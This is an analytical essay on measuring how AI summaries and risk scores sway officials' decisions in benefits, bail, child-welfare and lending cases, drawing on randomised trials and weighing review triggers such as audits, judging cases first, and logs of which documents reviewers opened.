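Measuring the flip rate requires two decisions on every file, one with the output and one without. The nearest practical method is to have the official decide from the source record, then read the AI output and decide again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, calls the share of changed decisions the "switch fraction" and describes this two-stage method as standard in recent studies. The method probably understates the influence of summaries, because in ordinary work officials read the summary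 first. In the experiment with product reviews, a summary had about twice the effect when people read it before the reviews.

The net shift is the change in the overall rate of an outcome. In the example it is 5 points towards refusal, because the 3 extra approvals offset 3 of the 8 lost ones. An organisation can estimate it from results it already records if it has two comparable groups of cases, one with the tool and one without. Random assignment is the best way to make the groups comparable.

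Weight of advice applies to decisions that are numbers, such as a credit limit:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If an officer first estimates $40,000, the software suggests $30,000 and the officer settles on $34,000, the weight of advice is 6,000/10,000, or 0.6. Zero means the officer ignored the advice, and one means the officer fully adopted it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out that the value can fall outside this range and is unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the software had suggested $39,900 and the officer had settled on $39,000 for some unrelated reason, the result would be 10.

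This measure needs an initial estimate, a final estimate, and advice on the same scale. A plain summary doesn't give an estimate, so the formula has no value for the advice. An organisation could ask several people to read only the summary and use their average estimate as the advice. The result would indicate how far the summary moved the officer towards that average.

### A test with a thousand files

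Suppose a benefits office randomly splits 1,000 files into two groups of 500. Officials decide the first group from the source record alone and approve 300 (60%). For the second group they also have an AI summary, and they approve 280 (56%). The net shift is 4 percentage points towards refusal.

The flip rate could be anywhere from 4% to 84%. At the low end, the summaries turn 4% of claims from approval to refusal and change nothing else. At the high end, they turn 44% from approval to refusal and 40% from refusal to approval. The approval rate falls from 60% to 56% in both cases (60 − 4 = 56 and 60 − 44 + 40 = 56), so an office that saw only the two approval rates could not tell whether the tool had changed a few decisions or most of them.

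A larger test would not solve this problem. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) proved that even unlimited data from a randomised test generally isn't enough to determine how many individuals a change harmed, and worked out the tightest possible limits on that number. Here, those limits put the share of claimants who lose an approval because of the summary between 4% and 44%.

Knowing more about the cases beforehand narrows the range of possible flip rates. Suppose half the files are strong claims, which officials approve 98% of the time without a summary and 96% with one. The other half are weak claims, which they approve 22% of the time without a summary and 16% with one. The overall rates are still 60% and 56%. But few strong claims can have flipped, since officials approved nearly all of them in both groups, and the highest possible flip rate over all files falls from 84% to 22%. A bank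 could sort its files this way with an ordinary credit score.

There is also the possibility that the shift is due to chance. Its standard error, which measures how much the result would vary between repeated tests, is

√(0.60 × 0.40/500 + 0.56 × 0.44/500) ≈ 0.031

or about 3.1 points. If the summaries had no effect on the approval rate, a gap of 4 points or more would still turn up in about one test in five. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 4-point shift at the usual 5% significance level, the office needs

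(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.56 × 0.44)/0.04² ≈ 2,400

files in each group.

A lender with 10,000 applications a month could collect these 4,800 files in two weeks, but an office with 100 claims a month would need four years. By then, its supplier would probably have replaced the model several times. If a small office tests 1,000 files and finds no significant effect, that offers little reassurance, because a test of that size would detect a real 4-point shift only about a quarter of the time. The Home Office's asylum pilot had 334 cases with summaries and 95 without. If officials granted about half of the claims, comparing groups of that size would reliably detect only a shift of about 16 points or more.

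A rule that applied only after someone had proved influence statistically would therefore exempt most small organisations in practice. A supplier could pool results from its customers, though one office may rely on summaries much more than another. Another option is the two-stage method, which compares each file with itself and so removes the differences between files. If summaries turned 6% of decisions into refusals and 2% into approvals, about 390 files would be enough to detect the same 4-point shift. Officials would have to read all 390 in full, which would take 130 hours at twenty minutes each.

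### Trials with real judges and social workers

The best-documented randomised test of this kind on official decisions took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019, and covered first hearings for people who had just been arrested. At these hearings, a judge either requires cash bail or releases the person on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new crime, and a further step turns the scores into a recommendation. Court staff calculated the assessment for every case but gave the printout to the judge only if the case number was even.

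*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang et al., 2020) analysed 1,891 early cases and found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner et al., 2024) then compared the decisions with the recommendations, including those the judge never saw.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
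|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bonds | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |

The net shift was only 0.4 points, but the judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 points more often after seeing it (standard error 2.0). Each decision that moved into agreement had to change, so the recommendations flipped at least about 5.6% of decisions, before allowing for sampling error. The table's figures are also consistent with a flip rate as high as 51%. The changes went in both directions. The judge required cash bail in 11% of cases instead of 15% where the recommendation was a signature bond, and in 52% instead of 43% where it was cash bail.

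Ben-Michael and colleagues found that this influence did not make the decisions more accurate. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the full experiment. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the assessment was available and 58% when it was not. Rearrests, missed court dates and days in jail did not change significantly. Griffin and colleagues suspect that the scores separated risky from safe people poorly, and that bail did little to deter anyone.

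A similar experiment in Utah did produce a clear net shift. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases that judges decided from paper files without a hearing. Judges released 18.3% of people without cash bail when they had no assessment and 23.6% when they had one. The Utah judges were harsher than the recommendations, so most of the changes were probably in the same direction and did not cancel out. The assessment may also have had more influence because judges were working from a short file with no lawyers present. If so, Utah is a better guide than Dane County to the work of a benefits official or an asylum caseworker.

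Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied social workers in a Colorado county who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For about half of 4,681 children, chosen at random, the workers could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care. Investigations did not increase, but more of them involved children at greater risk of harm. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a broader index of harm fell by a statistically significant amount.

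The workers investigated high-scoring children no more often than before, so they did not achieve this by following the score. Notes from their meetings suggest that seeing the score led them to discuss other information, such as recent changes in the family. An output can therefore improve decisions a good deal even if people agree with it no more often than before.

All three trials tested scores. A plain summary makes no recommendation, so a researcher can't count how often officials agreed with one. Independent readers could label each summary beforehand as leaning towards approval or refusal, and the researcher could then check whether seeing the summary moved officials' decisions in that direction.

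### Why override rates mislead

Override rates are ambiguous unless someone knows how much of the advice was wrong, and they also lack a baseline. In Dane County, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 24.5% of cases when it was available and in 30.1% when the judge had not seen it. The influence is visible only in the difference between these rates. The first rate alone looks like healthy independence, and an organisation that gives everyone the tool has no second rate to compare.

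Agreement is just as hard to interpret. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes cases in which a person's first view already matched the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on it. Conversely, the score influenced the Colorado workers even though they did not follow it. A high override rate might mean that reviewers are rejecting good advice. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that such a rate does not prove good oversight, and recommends that organisations combine such figures with reviews of individual cases.

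*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes planting known faults to see how many the reviewers catch. For drafts, the count should also distinguish edits that change the decision from edits that don't, because an official who corrects the tone of fifty drafted refusals has made fifty edits without changing any outcome. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes a design that records whether a reviewer replaced the underlying decision or kept it and only refined the explanation.

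### Review by stakes alone, and the danger of flooding reviewers

Because influence is so hard to establish, a trigger might work better if it depended on something easier to observe. Official advice helps little here because most of it covers how to oversee a tool rather than when. For example, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a checklist for human oversight (EDPS, 2026) that expressly leaves open when the law requires oversight.

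The simplest alternative is to require review whenever the stakes are high, regardless of how AI was used. The law firm DLA Piper suggests that high-stakes decisions may need a "four-eyes principle", under which a second person must check them. If a lender refuses 3,000 applications a month and a proper second reading takes twenty minutes, the reviews take 1,000 hours a month, the work of about six full-time employees.

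The main objection is that so many reviews would leave reviewers less attention for each one. In Poland's job centres, for example, advisers could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers between 2014 and 2019, but heavy workloads, poor training and unclear guidelines often kept them from doing so effectively, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had seen, which is evidence of the same effect within a single session. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, shows in a simulation that sending everything to a reviewer can be less safe than sending less, though the simulation assumes that reviewers tire. *READY or Not* (2026) adds that compulsory oversight can give false assurance when reviewers cannot do the checking.

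The objection depends on how quickly attention falls as reviewers take on more decisions. Suppose a team has 100 hours to review 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong. It can spend six minutes on each decision, or pick 200 at random and spend thirty minutes on each. If reviewers catch 80% of errors in thirty minutes and 10% in six, the narrower review finds 8 errors on average and the wider one finds 5. If they catch 20% in six minutes, the wider review finds 10. Without knowing these rates, a legislator can't be sure that widening a trigger will catch more errors.

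The flooding objection is weaker than its supporters sometimes suggest, because it assumes a fixed number of reviewers, and a law can require organisations to have enough of them. The ICO's *Human review* recommends that organisations give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough resources. That makes review more expensive, but a legislature may reasonably decide that a refused mortgage, unlike a refused store card, justifies twenty minutes of a second person's time.

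Tools with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

Reviewers could save time by checking only part of each case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *When Should Humans Step In?*, using 3,408 papers submitted to an AI conference. A language model rated each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. Adding human judgements on three well-chosen aspects predicted the final score almost as well as adding them on all ten. The result is probably optimistic, because another model had extracted the human judgements from old reviews. The method also picked the same three aspects for every paper. If a bank's reviewers checked only income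 and debts in every file, they might never read a letter that should have changed the decision.

### Exempting only summaries that link to their sources

Colorado exempts some summarising tools regardless of how easily a reader can check their summaries. A legislature could instead exempt a summary only if every statement links to the passage it came from. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, lists such citations among the things reviewers need if they are to do more than sign off. Most of the work falls on the supplier, who has to build the links once, and an honest supplier gains a clear way to qualify.

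The main objection, as with the linked medical summaries, is that links don't reveal omissions. Readers may also not follow the links, a problem the software company Narrativa (2026) raises on its blog.

The exemption would be more useful if the summary also had to list the documents it left out. In the mortgage example, the officer would see an entry such as "letter from previous bank, one page, not used" and might open the letter. This works for a file of separate documents, but not for a single fifty-page asylum interview in which the fact about the police chief is one sentence on page 38. The tool would also have to list the passages it skipped, and that list could be longer than the summary.

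### Judging the case before reading the AI text

A rule could exempt a decision from further review if the official recorded a judgement based on the source record before seeing any AI text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this order, and also recommends that officials give a reason when they agree with the tool, not just when they disagree. Narrativa describes research that gives some experimental support for this order. People over-relied on AI less often when they had to form their own assessment first, but explanations alone did not have the same effect.

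The rule adds little work for a score, because an official can read the file, write down a view and then spend a few seconds on the score. For a summary, it removes most of the benefit. Asylum caseworkers who had to judge a claim from the transcript first would lose the time that summaries saved in the Home Office's pilot, and would then spend more time reading the summary. Employers would resist, and staff under pressure might write "refuse, subject to summary" on every file and carry on as before. Officials might also keep a mistaken first view when the summary included something they had missed.

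The rule is more practical if it applies only to a random sample. If the lender with 10,000 applications a month required an initial judgement on 5% of them, those 500 files would take about 167 hours at twenty minutes each, the work of one employee. The lender would still save time on the other 95%. It would also get a new estimate each month of how often summaries change decisions, based on more than the 390 files needed in the earlier calculation. Applicants outside the sample would benefit only if the lender acted on the results.

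### Random audits and reclassification

In an audit of decisions, someone who has seen neither the summary nor the outcome decides a sample of files again from the source record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests auditing a sample of the cases in which staff agreed with the tool, since complaints and override logs tend to miss these cases. An audit of 200 files takes about 67 hours. It has a 98% chance of including at least one affected decision if a decisive omission affects 2% of decisions, and a 63% chance if it affects 0.5%.

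Careful people often disagree about the same file even without AI, which makes the results hard to interpret. If auditors disagree with 12% of the decisions that officials made with summaries and 9% of those made without them, the tool accounts for only about 3 percentage points. The bank therefore needs to keep deciding some files without the tool, and samples of 200 are too small to establish a difference of that size. Auditors can avoid part of the problem by checking each summary against its file for missing facts, as the Home Office's specialists did, but this measures the quality of the summary rather than its effect on decisions.

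An audit also comes too late for most applicants. A rule could address this by making audit findings a trigger for review. If the auditors found that a summary had left out a decisive fact in more than, say, 1% of files, the bank would have to offer a review to everyone it had refused since the last clean audit. That would be expensive, so banks would have a strong reason to find faults early, but also a reason to choose lenient auditors.

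Reclassification would deal with drift by requiring an organisation to reassess a tool whenever the supplier changes the model or the organisation changes how it uses the tool. American bank supervisors and the Financial Stability Board already recommend something similar for other kinds of risk. The case for this duty rests on how quickly software changes rather than on trial evidence. An organisation could keep the cost down by storing 200 old files, running each new version on them and comparing the summaries with the previous ones. CHAP's design would also help, because it lets an organisation search reviewers' corrections by model version.

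This duty would still miss officers who gradually stop opening files, unless the rule set a threshold that anyone can check. For example, it could require the tool to be reclassified once officers open the source record in fewer than 60% of refusals. The organisation would then need to know how often officers open that record.

### Records of what the reviewer opened

Most systems that display documents can record who opened which ones and when. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the European Commission's online forum Futurium, observes that many organisations can show that a doctor overrode an AI recommendation, but far fewer can show what the doctor saw at the time. The ICO asks organisations to log overrides with reasons. A log of opened documents would also cover the much larger number of cases without an override.

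Such a log could become part of the trigger. For example, a law could require human review of any adverse consequential decision if the person who made it had seen AI-written text about the applicant and had not opened the source record. Colorado's law calls for a reviewer to consider primary evidence once its trigger has been met. This rule would apply the same test to the first decision-maker and use the result to determine whether a review takes place. It would cover the loan officer who refused the mortgage after reading one page, and nobody would have to prove how the page affected the officer's thinking or whether "income irregular" is an inference.

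It would also take less time than review by stakes alone. If the lender's officers open the file in 70% of their 3,000 refusals, the other 900 need a second reading, which takes 300 hours a month instead of 1,000. The lender can reduce this further by getting officers to open more files, which is the purpose of the rule.

An officer who knows the rule can click through sixty pages in a minute without reading them, and the log will look perfect. Recording the time spent on each page would make this harder, but it would also mean monitoring employees closely and would make slow readers look more diligent than quick ones. Even reviewers who make an effort can look for the wrong things. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran routine checks instead of looking for evidence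 that would expose a fault.

A log is therefore better evidence that a review was inadequate than that it was adequate. If the manager in the catering example opened none of the nine rejected bids, the log shows that the approval was no check on the shortlist. If the manager opened all nine, someone would still have to ask what the manager found in them. A rule could treat an unopened file as proof of inadequate review, while leaving a review open to challenge even if the file was opened. It could also require random audits to test whether officers who open files catch more omissions than officers who don't.
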